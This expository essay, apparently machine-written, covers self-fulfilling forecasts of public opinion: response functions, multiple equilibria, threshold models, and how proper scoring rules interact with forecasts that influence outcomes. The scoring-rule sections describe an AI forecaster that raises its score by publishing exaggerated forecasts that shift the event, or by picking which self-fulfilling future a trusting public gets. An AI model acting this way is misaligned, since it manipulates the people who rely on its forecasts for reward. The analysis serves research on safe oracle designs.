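# Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts of collective opinion

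## When a forecast of opinion can come true in more than one way

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that proves accurate once people have heard and reacted to it. Forecasts of public opinion can be self-fulfilling because the people whose views they describe are also their audience. Sometimes two or more different forecasts about the same question would each come true in this way.

Suppose much of a country's population trusts a certain AI system, and in 2026 someone asks it whether most adults there will think in 2046 that raising animals for food is wrong. If the AI says yes and predicts 70%, the forecast spreads, some people reconsider the arguments, some who already held the view start to say so, politicians and food companies adjust, and a survey in 2046 finds 70%. If the AI says no and predicts 20%, the view comes to seem unlikely to catch on, fewer people adopt it or admit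 to it, and the survey finds 20%. Either forecast turns out to be accurate, so anyone who graded the AI only by comparing forecasts with outcomes would have to give it a perfect score in both cases.

A few terms make the case easier to handle. *Consensus* will mean the share of a stated group that endorses a stated view at a stated date, so 20% is a consensus figure just as much as 70% is. The *response function*, written g, is the rule that links forecasts to outcomes: publish the forecast p, and the outcome g(p) follows. A forecast is self-fulfilling when g(p) = p, and *multiplicity* means that more than one p passes that test. The *no-forecast baseline* is the outcome that would occur if the AI published nothing. With some made-up numbers, the case might look like this:

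| Forecast published in 2026 | Share endorsing the view in 2046 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | n/a |
| 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 45% | 38% | 7 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 90% | 74% | 16 points |

In this example, the AI can't avoid the problem by reporting the baseline of 45%, because publishing that forecast makes it wrong. When people hear that the view will still lack a majority after twenty years, some lose interest, and the figure drops to 38%. A forecast like this, which would have been right if it hadn't been published, is self-defeating. The same thing happens in road traffic when a navigation service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up.

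In the last row, a forecast of 90% raises endorsement 29 points above the baseline, more than any other forecast in the table, but the result still falls 16 points short of the forecast. A forecast can therefore persuade people without coming true. It can also be accurate without influencing anyone. If nobody listened to the AI, the outcome would be 45% whatever it published, and 45% would be the only accurate forecast. Weather forecasters are ordinarily in this position, since their forecasts don't affect the weather.

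### From no accurate forecast to at least one

The worry that forecasts change what they predict is about a century old, and at first the concern was that no public forecast could come true. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the quantities it predicted, making the forecast wrong. Morgenstern thought this was a problem for predictions about society in general, in contrast to predictions of natural events such as eclipses, which forecasts don't affect.

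In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a prediction that makes itself come true. His best-known example is a bank run. A rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, it does fail. If everyone had expected the bank to stay open, they would have left their money where it was, and that expectation would have come true too.

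The replies to Morgenstern came in 1954. Herbert Simon looked at election forecasts, where some voters may move towards the predicted winner (the bandwagon effect) and others towards the predicted loser (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, looked at prices. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. By this definition, if an AI gives the same answer in a million separate conversations, that answer is a public prediction, even if each conversation is confidential and nobody publishes the answer.

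Both papers showed that at least one public forecast comes true if the outcome lies within fixed bounds and the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Accurate public forecasts are therefore not impossible in principle, contrary to Morgenstern's argument.

Later work has mostly continued to ask whether an accurate forecast exists and whether anyone can find it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of market exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. By contrast, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses recent tools from machine learning to prove that a forecaster who is allowed to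 randomise can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, and can find them efficiently, even where the response function is discontinuous. Perdomo also shows that such predictions can pass the test of 1954 and be perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

Two rival forecasts can also both meet this standard. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani only needed to show that at least one self-fulfilling forecast exists, because their opponent had claimed that there were none. For the animal question, 20% and 70% both qualify, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

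### Why opinion is a likely place for this

Many response functions have only one self-fulfilling forecast. To have two, the forecast must pull opinion strongly towards itself. In the table, somewhere between 45% and 70%, raising the published figure by one point must raise actual endorsement by more than one point. This condition is demanding, and whether real forecasts ever meet it is an empirical question. But there are reasons to expect that forecasts of opinion are more likely to meet it than forecasts of, say, harvests.

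The most familiar mechanism is conformity. Psychologists had observed by the 1950s that people shift towards what they take to be the majority view. People learn what that view is from opinion polls or, before a majority exists, from a forecast they trust. A forecast can also move people towards the side expected to lose. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to quick mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness, and they note that published findings differ on how strong each effect is. Their relative strength affects how many forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If the underdog effect were stronger at every forecast level, higher forecasts would always produce lower endorsement, and a continuous response function that only slopes downwards has exactly one self-fulfilling forecast.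 There can be more than one only if the bandwagon effect is stronger over at least part of the range.

Under social pressure, people also hide unpopular views and say in public that they want something other than what they privately want. The economist Timur Kuran named this *preference falsification* in 1987. A clear majority can privately favour a reform while an equally clear majority publicly opposes it, because each person takes the others at their word. Everyone has a threshold of visible support at which speaking honestly becomes worth the risk. When a few people reach theirs and speak up, the added support can bring others to theirs. A forecast of 70% support might start such a cascade by making future support look large, while a forecast of 20% might keep everybody quiet.

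If the 2046 survey records what people will say with their names attached, the forecast could come true by changing what people say without changing what they believe. Anonymous answers would be harder to shift this way, at least at first. Over twenty years the difference between the two kinds of survey shrinks, because young people learn mostly from what their elders are willing to say aloud. Kuran argued that views one generation only professes can become the sincere views of the next.

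A forecast can also come true by serving as evidence. Someone who hears that most people will accept a moral view after two more decades of argument may reasonably infer that the arguments for it are good. Most people form most of their beliefs about trade policy or medicine in a similar way. The forecast therefore gives people a reason to hold the belief it predicts, and on moral questions there is less other evidence to compete with that reason. If engineers wrongly agree that a bridge is safe, its collapse can reveal their mistake, but moral errors are often harder to detect. In the discussion under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a post on whether AI could do philosophy as it does science, one commenter suggests that philosophy is distinctive because people easily get stuck in wrong answers, since contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and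 reality often provides no correction. If so, whole populations could get stuck as well as individual philosophers, and two populations could get stuck on different answers.

### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

A food company or a ministry might put such a question to an AI just to help it plan. Others have a more ambitious reason. They hope that AI systems will help with philosophy, and they have run into the problem of how to tell whether the systems are any good at it.

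Developers can check a proof in mathematics but have no comparable way to check answers in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls this the biggest part of the challenge. Wei Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, worries that almost nobody is working on how to make AI philosophically competent, or on what philosophical competence consists of. The post on Williamson presents the opposing view that philosophy is one more science and that an AI able to automate the others could automate it too, though its author thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right.

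What people later agree on could serve as the missing answer key. Their beliefs after long argument are presumably better evidence than their current ones, and predictions of those later beliefs can eventually be scored. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018)Looks at a more modest, related idea. It examines whether a machine could predict judgments that people reach only through slow analysis, research and discussion, such as medical advice or the verdict in a criminal trial. The code page for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a headline about a city council voting to impeach its mayor. A reader can guess immediately whether the headline is true, but has to do some research to be sure. The slow judgment in that example can be checked against a fact, but on a question such as the ethics of eating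 meat, it may be the only thing available to score a prediction against.

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, comes closer to the opening case. The preprint proposes treating AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, partly as a forecasting problem, so that predictions of where values are heading inform what the systems aim at. One test used the General Social Survey, which has followed American opinion since 1972. The language model GPT-4o received the share of respondents who said that same-sex relations were not wrong, which rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, and predicted 69% for 2024. The survey found 55%, though a change in how it reached people may account for some of the fall. The preprint treats such forecasts as information for democratic debate, with no authority of their own to settle what AI should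 do.

In the terms used in 1954, GPT-4o's forecast of 69% was a private prediction. No respondent had seen it, so it could not affect whether it came true. That would change if such forecasts guided widely used AI systems and the public knew what they predicted.

Betting markets could also make a consensus visible. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed that scientists stake their reputations on disputed questions through such a market. He imagines the odds being "treated socially as the current academic consensus" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling on Science*, 2005). A bet on a scientific breakthrough by a given date can be settled by whether the breakthrough happens, but a bet on a moral question would have to be settled some other way. If it were settled by later opinion, odds that everyone already treated as the consensus would help produce the opinion that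 settled the bet.

Bentham's Bulldog prefers checks that don't depend on public opinion. One is to look for convergence among AI models built in different ways. Another, which the essay credits to Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent systems on different rules of reasoning, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that system on the questions that can't be checked. These methods avoid the feedback, at least until new models train on text by people who have already heard the answer. The essay also considers the view that moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions. On that view, a prediction of human attitudes comes much closer to being the answer itself. But it would have to predict attitudes under ideal conditions, and people may not be in those conditions if an AI they favour has just told them what they will believe.

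None of these writers proposes exactly what happens in the opening case. But if their hopes are combined with a large and trusting audience, somebody will ask for the 2046 figure and read it as a hint about whether eating animals is wrong. By then the forecast may have helped to create the agreement it predicts, which would make that agreement weaker evidence. The AI also has two accurate figures it could give. Does it choose between them, or does its training simply produce one? If it chooses, accuracy can't be the standard, so what should be? The people of that country asked only for a prediction, so what right does the AI, or the company that built it, have to decide which of two futures they get?

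## Models of opinion with several self-fulfilling forecasts

The two accurate figures in the opening case, 20% and 70%, came from a made-up table. Whether a response function could really produce such a pair depends on its shape, which is easiest to see on a graph with the published forecast p on the horizontal axis and the outcome g(p) on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is self-fulfilling wherever the curve g meets that line.

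Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this picture to explain the existence theorem of 1954. A pencil tracing the curve starts on the left edge, at the outcome that follows a forecast of 0%. That point is on or above the diagonal because no share can be negative. The pencil must finish on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no share can exceed 100%. If it never leaves the paper or the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, g(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so if g is continuous, the difference equals zero for some p from 0 to 1.

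The argument can fail if g is discontinuous. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case in which the outcome is 1 after any forecast up to one half and 0 after any higher one. The curve jumps down across the diagonal, so every forecast is wrong, and a forecaster who keeps publishing the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Upward jumps don't cause this problem. If people only ever conform, a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and at least one forecast comes true even if g has gaps.

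A forecaster who knows g can solve g(p) = p and publish the solution, without making repeated adjustments. Grunberg and Modigliani made this point in *Reflexive Prediction*, replying to the philosopher Roger Buck, who they said had misunderstood their theorem. Buck had thought that each forecast adjusted for the public's reaction would, once published, cause a new reaction that falsified it, so the adjusting would never end.

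The graph also shows why having more than one self-fulfilling forecast requires a stretch where an extra point on the forecast adds more than a point to the outcome. Suppose 20% and 70% are both self-fulfilling. Between them the forecast and the outcome both rise by 50 points, so the curve's average slope is 1. Unless the curve follows the diagonal the whole way, its slope must be greater than 1 over some stretch and less than 1 over another. A curve with a steep stretch can still cross the diagonal only once, though, in which case only one forecast is self-fulfilling.

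The slope at a crossing also determines what happens to small errors. Suppose a forecaster starts one point away from a self-fulfilling forecast and then repeatedly publishes the outcome that the last forecast produced. The error halves each time if the slope is 0.5, which makes the forecast *stable*, and nearly doubles if the slope is 1.8, which makes it *unstable*. A curve that starts above the diagonal first crosses to below it, at a slope below 1, and must cross back above it, at a slope above 1, before it can cross to below again. Two neighbouring stable forecasts therefore have an unstable one between them. This unstable forecast is the border between their *basins*, the sets of starting forecasts from which repeated revision leads to one or the other.

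The machine-learning literature uses "stable" differently. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model brings about, and they note that there can be more than one such model. For a single forecast graded on accuracy, this just means self-fulfilling, so a forecast can be performatively stable even if every small departure from it grows.

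### Thresholds and conformity

A steep stretch in g means that many people change sides within a narrow range of forecasts. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a simple account of how that could happen. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the share of the others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Let F(x) be the share of people with thresholds at or below x. If a share r is rioting now, F(r) will be rioting a moment later. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r, which is where the graph of F meets the diagonal, just as the graph of g does at a self-fulfilling forecast.

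In this model, a change in one person's threshold can greatly change the outcome. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

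He also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25%. When the standard deviation is small, the curve F crosses the diagonal three times, and the riot stops growing at the lowest crossing, with about six people or fewer. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2 percentage points, the two lower crossings merge and disappear, and nearly everyone riots. So the model has several equilibria when thresholds are clustered tightly enough, and in the right place, for F to rise back above the diagonal after falling below it.

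Granovetter's riot always begins with nobody rioting, so it stops at the first crossing, and the higher ones make no difference. A forecast can change the starting point. If people respond to the share they expect in 2046, and an AI they trust forecasts 78%, the process starts at 78%. Thomas Schelling, who was working on similar models at about the same time, looked at all the resting points. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that there may be several.

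*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) derives a similar result from individual choices. Each person picks yes (+1) or no (−1) based on a private lean h towards one side, a wish of strength J to match the average choice they expect, and personal quirks that look random from outside. The parameter β is large when these quirks matter little. If everyone correctly expects the average choice m, then m = tanh(βh + βJm), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

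This equation has one solution when βJ is 1 or less, and three when βJ is above 1 and the private lean isn't too strong. With no private lean, βJ equals the slope of the response function at an even split, so the condition βJ > 1 is the slope condition in another form. The model also assumes that everyone expects the same average. It doesn't explain the source of that expectation, which could be a trusted public forecast.

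### A worked example

Take the question about eating animals again, with new numbers. Suppose 20% of adults will endorse the view whatever anyone predicts, 20% never will, and the other 60% follow the forecast. The response function is

g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + exp(−12(p − 0.5)))

The fraction at the end gives the share of followers who endorse the view after hearing forecast p. It follows an S-shaped curve, close to zero for low forecasts, one half at 50%, and close to one for high forecasts. In Granovetter's terms, the followers have thresholds centred on 50%. Two thirds of them, or 40% of all adults, have thresholds between 37% and 63%, and over that range the slope of g is above 1. In Brock and Durlauf's terms, the followers have no private leaning either way and βJ = 3. Followers make up 60% of the public, so the slope of g at 50% is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

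Three forecasts come true: about 22%, 50% and 78%. At 22% and 78% the slope is about 0.23, so each revision removes roughly three quarters of any small error. A forecast of exactly 50% is just as accurate, but it's unstable. A forecaster who starts at 49% and keeps publishing the latest outcome as the next forecast will drift to about 22%, while one who starts at 51% will drift to about 78%.

Without a forecast, the followers have no figure to go by. Suppose a quarter of them endorse the view for their own reasons. They make up 15% of the public, and adding the 20% who always endorse the view gives a no-forecast baseline of 35%. As in the first example, publishing the baseline makes it wrong, because a forecast of 35% yields about 28.5%. Publishing 28.5% would yield 24%, publishing 24% would yield a little under 23%, and the revisions would end at 22%. The baseline lies in the basin of the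 low forecast, so an AI that started there and corrected its errors would lower endorsement by 13 points, even if no one intended it.

### How much influence multiplicity takes

This example assumes that everybody hears the forecast and that most people act on it. Suppose only a fraction a of the public reacts, and the rest remain at 35%. The response function becomes a·g(p) + 0.35(1 − a), and its self-fulfilling forecasts move:

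| Share of the public that reacts | Low forecast | Unstable forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 24% | 52% | 72% |
| 85% | 25% | 55% | 68% |
| 80% | 25% | none | none |
| 50% | 30% | none | none |

As the AI loses influence, the high forecast falls and the unstable one rises until they merge near 60%, when a is about 0.80. At lower values of a, only the low forecast remains. If the AI reached 80% of the public and published a forecast of 78%, the outcome would be 69%.

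The weakened curve can have a slope above 1 and still produce only one self-fulfilling forecast. Its steepest slope is 1.8a, which exceeds 1 whenever a is above 0.56, but there is only one such forecast when a is between 0.56 and 0.80. This is because the people who don't react keep the total near their baseline of 35%, which puts the upper part of the curve below the diagonal. If the baseline were 50%, they would favour neither side, and there would be several self-fulfilling forecasts until a fell to 0.56. With a baseline of 65%, the low forecast would disappear instead of the high one. A forecaster with moderate influence is therefore more likely to have a choice of self-fulfilling forecasts when opinion would be fairly evenly divided without a forecast.

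Weaker conformity has a similar effect. Replacing the 12 in the formula with 6 makes followers respond half as sharply and lowers the slope at 50% to 0.9. The only forecast that then comes true is 50%, even if the whole public listens.

A minority of contrarians can also reduce several self-fulfilling forecasts to one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) separates "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. In its model, a group made up almost entirely of trackers has self-fulfilling expectations, while a group with a significant proportion of hermits has a single resting point that doesn't depend on what people expect. In the worked example, if a little over a fifth of the followers, about 13% of all adults, reacted in the opposite direction to the rest, the slope at 50% would fall to 1 and the two outer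 forecasts would disappear.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that several self-fulfilling forecasts exist only when the forecaster has a near-monopoly on people's attention or people conform very strongly. Neither condition holds for an ordinary pundit.

### Rival forecasters

AI systems from different companies may publish different forecasts. Suppose two AIs have equal audiences, and one publishes 22% while the other publishes 78%. Half the public responds to each figure, the overall share comes out at 50%, and both forecasts miss by 28 points. Either forecast would have been right if both AIs had published it. Competitors who care only about accuracy therefore have a reason to publish the same number, but no reason to prefer 22% to 78% or the reverse.

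One AI can also make it harder for a rival's high forecast to come true. If the first keeps publishing 22% to its own audience, the rival must reach about 86% of the public before any high forecast comes true. It would need to reach only 80% if the remaining people heard no forecast.

When rivals adjust to the same data, though, they can together create several self-fulfilling forecasts even if neither could alone. Suppose both AIs revise their forecasts after each survey. Each reaches half the public and the steepest slope is 1.8, so a one-point change by one of them moves the outcome by at most 0.9 points. A company that measured only its own influence would find a figure below 1 and might conclude that it had no choice of forecasts to make.

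Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, do this calculation properly with a *reflexivity matrix*, which records how strongly each forecaster's output can move every forecaster's best next output. They then take the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the whole system amplifies a disturbance in the long run. If the radius is below 1, there is a single equilibrium, and repeated retraining reaches it from any starting point, though more slowly as the radius approaches 1. For the two AIs, all four entries are 0.9 and the spectral radius is 1.8, the same as for one AI with the whole audience. Splitting a market among companies whose systems learn from the same surveys does not weaken the feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that a radius above 1 only removes the guarantee, and some such systems still settle down.

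Competition may also lead forecasters to submit probabilities they don't believe. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) analyses contests in which many entrants predict a few yes-or-no events. Each entrant ends up drawing one possible outcome at random, in proportion to its probability, and putting 100% on it. Whoever drew the right outcome wins. The forecasts don't affect the events in that model, so it doesn't describe the animal question. But if companies competed to make the single best forecast, the public could be reacting to figures chosen for their chance of winning.

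Perdomo's earlier guarantee applied to a single forecaster who randomises, and Farina and Perdomo extend it to several forecasters at once. They call a lottery over forecasts stable if no single fixed forecast would have had a lower average error on the outcomes that the lottery produces. Common learning methods produce a stable lottery if the forecaster draws at random from the forecasts made during learning. But randomising makes multiplicity worse, because it replaces the two candidates in the worked example with infinitely many. A lottery between 22% and 78% is stable at any odds, since each forecast is correct whenever it is drawn.

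### When the forecaster doesn't know g

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster knows the whole response function. Palacio-Vera calls this requirement stringent because it includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. For a group of trackers, he sees the forecaster's credibility as the main obstacle to a correct public prediction.

Even an accurate track record may not reveal other self-fulfilling forecasts. An AI that publishes 22% and gets 22% has learned one point on the curve, which doesn't indicate that 78% would have worked too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a forecaster sees there give it no reason to doubt its model. To find out whether a very different forecast would also work, someone would have to publish it and observe the result, or estimate the result from other evidence. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe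 that estimate as a problem of causal inference, because a shock that changes one system's output may also change the data that another system learns from.

A small mistake about g can change the number of self-fulfilling forecasts. The followers in the example have thresholds centred on 50%. If the centre were above roughly 57%, the high forecast wouldn't exist, and if it were below about 43%, the low one wouldn't. A forecaster who knew only that the centre was between 40% and 60% wouldn't know whether there was more than one self-fulfilling forecast to choose from.

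An AI forecaster that is wrong about the centre might not find out quickly. Suppose the true centre is 57%, but the AI believes it is 50% and publishes 78%. The outcome is 75.5%, so it publishes that next and gets 74%. The errors keep shrinking, and more than a dozen forecasts in a row each miss by less than a point, which is well within the error of an ordinary opinion survey. During that run the AI appears to have found a self-fulfilling forecast, although there is none nearby. Then the decline speeds up, and the figure falls through 50% and ends at 21%.

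With one question and a known g, a computer can easily find every self-fulfilling forecast by tracing the curve. The task is harder for an AI that answers thousands of connected questions, because its forecast on one can move opinion on the others. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem with many quantities. When its measure of feedback, which corresponds to the slope, is below 1, simple retraining converges fast. When the measure is even slightly above 1, finding a close approximation to even one performatively stable point is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that always has a solution but for which computer scientists don't expect a fast general method. This is a worst-case result, and the search may be easier for real opinion. But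 1 is also the point above which there can be several self-fulfilling sets of forecasts, so an AI might publish the first one it finds without ever comparing it with another.

### When opinion moves slowly

In the basic model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each deployment as though it were the first. A population that hears a forecast of 78% after a decade of hearing 22% would respond just as if it had never heard 22%, which is implausible for moral views.

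Suppose instead that opinion stands at 35% today, and that each year it moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards g(p), the level that the published forecast would eventually produce. After 20 years it has covered 88% of the original distance. The arithmetic is then the same as for an AI that reaches 88% of the public, so the stable self-fulfilling forecasts for 2046 are about 24% and 70%. By 2041, after 15 years, opinion has covered only 79% of the distance. This is slightly too little for the high forecast to exist, so an AI asked about 2041 has only one accurate answer. Long-range questions are more likely to have several self-fulfilling forecasts because the published forecast has more time to change opinion.

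When opinion adjusts slowly, the final level of endorsement can also depend on what the AI published earlier. Suppose the AI publishes 78% every year for a while and then switches to publishing the latest survey figure. If it switches after four years, endorsement has reached just under 50% and drifts back down to 22%. If it switches after five, endorsement has reached 53% and keeps rising to 78%. The final levels differ by 56 points, even though the AI follows the same policy after the switch.

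Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, found the same dependence on starting points in a simulation of hiring. A company trains a hiring rule on its past applicants. If fewer than 30% of the people it hires belong to a certain group, fewer members of that group apply in the next round, and if more than 30% do, more apply, up to half of all applicants. Group membership is unrelated to productivity. One run began with a rule that favoured the group and another with a rule that disfavoured it. After 300 rounds both companies had learned nearly the same rule, which ignored group membership, but in the second run few members of the group were still applying.

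Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) observe in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers can change an AI system's behaviour within days, while laws and cultural norms take months or years to follow. They argue that the timing and scale of a release may therefore decide which basin a society settles in. An AI that revised its forecast every week would issue new forecasts long before any survey showed how people had responded to the first. Its early forecasts could move opinion from one basin to another while the data still looked like the baseline.

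## Which forecast scoring rules and training procedures select

Squared error is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. If developers grade an AI's forecast of a share this way, every self-fulfilling forecast gets a perfect grade, as 20% and 70% both did in the opening case. An AI that cared only about this grade would have no reason to publish one figure rather than the other, even with more data or skill.

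Survey noise breaks some ties between forecasts. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 1.3 points if the true share is 22% or 78%, and about 1.6 points if it is 50%. An AI that maximized expected accuracy would therefore avoid forecasting 50%, but it would have no reason to prefer 22% or 78% over the other.

When developers ask for probabilities instead of shares, the grading method has a much larger effect on which forecast wins.

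### Scores for probabilities

A single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability. A *proper scoring rule* instead awards points based on the stated probability and the outcome, so that forecasters expect the most points when they state the probability they believe. Under the quadratic score, for example, a forecaster who states probability p on a yes-or-no question gets 2p − p² − (1 − p)² points if the answer is yes and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it is no. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects 0.58 points from saying 70%, 0.50 from saying 90% and 0.40 from saying 100%. The logarithmic score, another example, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train large language models to predict text by minimizing the negative of this score.

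Honest forecasting is the best strategy under these rules only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules takes this lack of effect for granted. McCarthy, however, stated the assumption explicitly in 1956. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped it and worked out what forecasters would then do. They were interested in "oracle" AI, a proposed design that makes forecasts but pursues no goals of its own, and so might be safer than an AI that acts.

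In their main example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes probability p, the true probability becomes

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The formula is just a convenient way to get three self-fulfilling forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table gives their expected quadratic scores and those of the two most extreme forecasts the AI could publish.

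| Published probability of a run | True probability after publication | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Among the self-fulfilling forecasts, 10% and 90% tie under the quadratic score, and 60% scores worst. The quadratic score rewards justified confidence, and the AI can be as confident of calm as of panic. The score does not account for depositors being worse off in a panic.

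### Why the middle forecast loses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between two others never scores highest of the three. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only honest forecasts get the best expected score.

For any fixed forecast, the expected score is a weighted average of two fixed payoffs, so it moves along a straight line as the true probability changes. Honest forecasters always use the best forecast for the true probability, so their expected score follows whichever of these lines is highest at each point. The upper edge of the lines is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, so any point between two others lies below the straight line that joins them. Since 60% lies between 10% and 90%, it must score less than some weighted average of the two, and so at least one of them must score higher.

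The same argument applies to questions with more than two answers. Suppose the public could settle on any of three moral views, and that a confident forecast of any one of them would be self-fulfilling, as would a forecast of equal odds. An AI that chose the best-scoring of these forecasts would never pick equal odds.

The scoring method can also break the tie between shares. Suppose developers grade the opening forecasts one survey respondent at a time, treating 20% as the probability that each respondent endorses the view. Individual answers are easier to predict when the public splits 20 to 80 than when it splits 70 to 30, so the average quadratic score is 0.68 for the 20% forecast and 0.58 for the 70% forecast. This gives the AI a reason to publish 20% that has nothing to do with animals. The developers may have graded individual answers only because the data came in that form.

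### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate

The forecast with the highest score in the bank table isn't self-fulfilling. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability of a run is 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.892. Once the AI is willing to be slightly wrong, calm and panic no longer tie. Panic scores higher because announcing that a run is certain leaves a 5.4% chance of no run, while announcing that a run is impossible leaves an 8.1% chance of one. The logarithmic score also favors overstating the chance of a run, but by less, because it penalizes misplaced certainty severely. Its best forecast is about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%.

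The AI can raise its expected score by moving slightly away from the self-fulfilling forecast of 90%. If it publishes 91%, the true probability rises to 90.6%. The forecast is now off by 0.4 points, but this barely lowers the score because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Meanwhile, a run has become slightly more predictable, so the expected score rises from 0.82 to 0.83. A self-fulfilling forecast can only be the best one if small changes to it wouldn't affect the event, or if extra certainty wouldn't raise the score, as happens at exactly 50% under the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for smooth response functions drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the chance of such a coincidence is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The problem arises even when there is only one self-fulfilling forecast and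 the response function has a slope below 1 everywhere.

If the response function is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast on a yes-or-no question can be too extreme by up to 25 percentage points under the quadratic score and about 11 under the logarithmic score.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical size of the errors by generating 1,000 random response functions for a question with five possible answers and searching for the forecast with the highest quadratic score under each. They abandoned 52 runs that took more than two minutes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities in the other 948 was 0.100, which is about how far off an AI would be if it overstated one answer by seven percentage points and understated another by seven. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs.

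These figures come from a toy model whose response functions were linear and randomly generated, not based on how any real audience behaves. Apart from degenerate cases, linear functions of this kind have only one self-fulfilling forecast, so the simulation measures how much a score-maximiser exaggerates but can't show which of several self-fulfilling forecasts an AI would favour.

For yes-or-no questions, designers can reduce the exaggeration as far as they like with an exponential scoring rule, but the penalty for a misstatement then varies enormously with the probability. Suppose the true probability moves by at most one percentage point for each point the forecast moves, and the designers want errors below one percentage point. Under the exponential rule, a misstatement near 67% then lowers the forecaster's expected score by about 17 million times as much as the same misstatement near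 50%. An AI trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule this accurate has penalties that vary exponentially, and that for questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The exponential rule also makes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts for the AI. An honest forecaster's expected score rises with the probability of one of the two outcomes, whichever the designers listed first. For the bank, the AI would publish a little over 90% if they had listed the run first, and a little under 10% if they had listed calm first. The forecast would be almost exactly accurate either way. (Joint scoring of several forecasters and reports that give a set of values are attempts to avoid this kind of built-in preference.)

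### Retraining and where it starts

All of this concerns a forecaster that seeks the highest score while accounting for its own influence on the event. The forecast it finds is called *performatively optimal*. In ordinary machine learning, developers often instead collect outcomes, fit the model to them, release it, and repeat. In each round they treat the latest outcomes as given, without considering whether a different forecast might have changed them.

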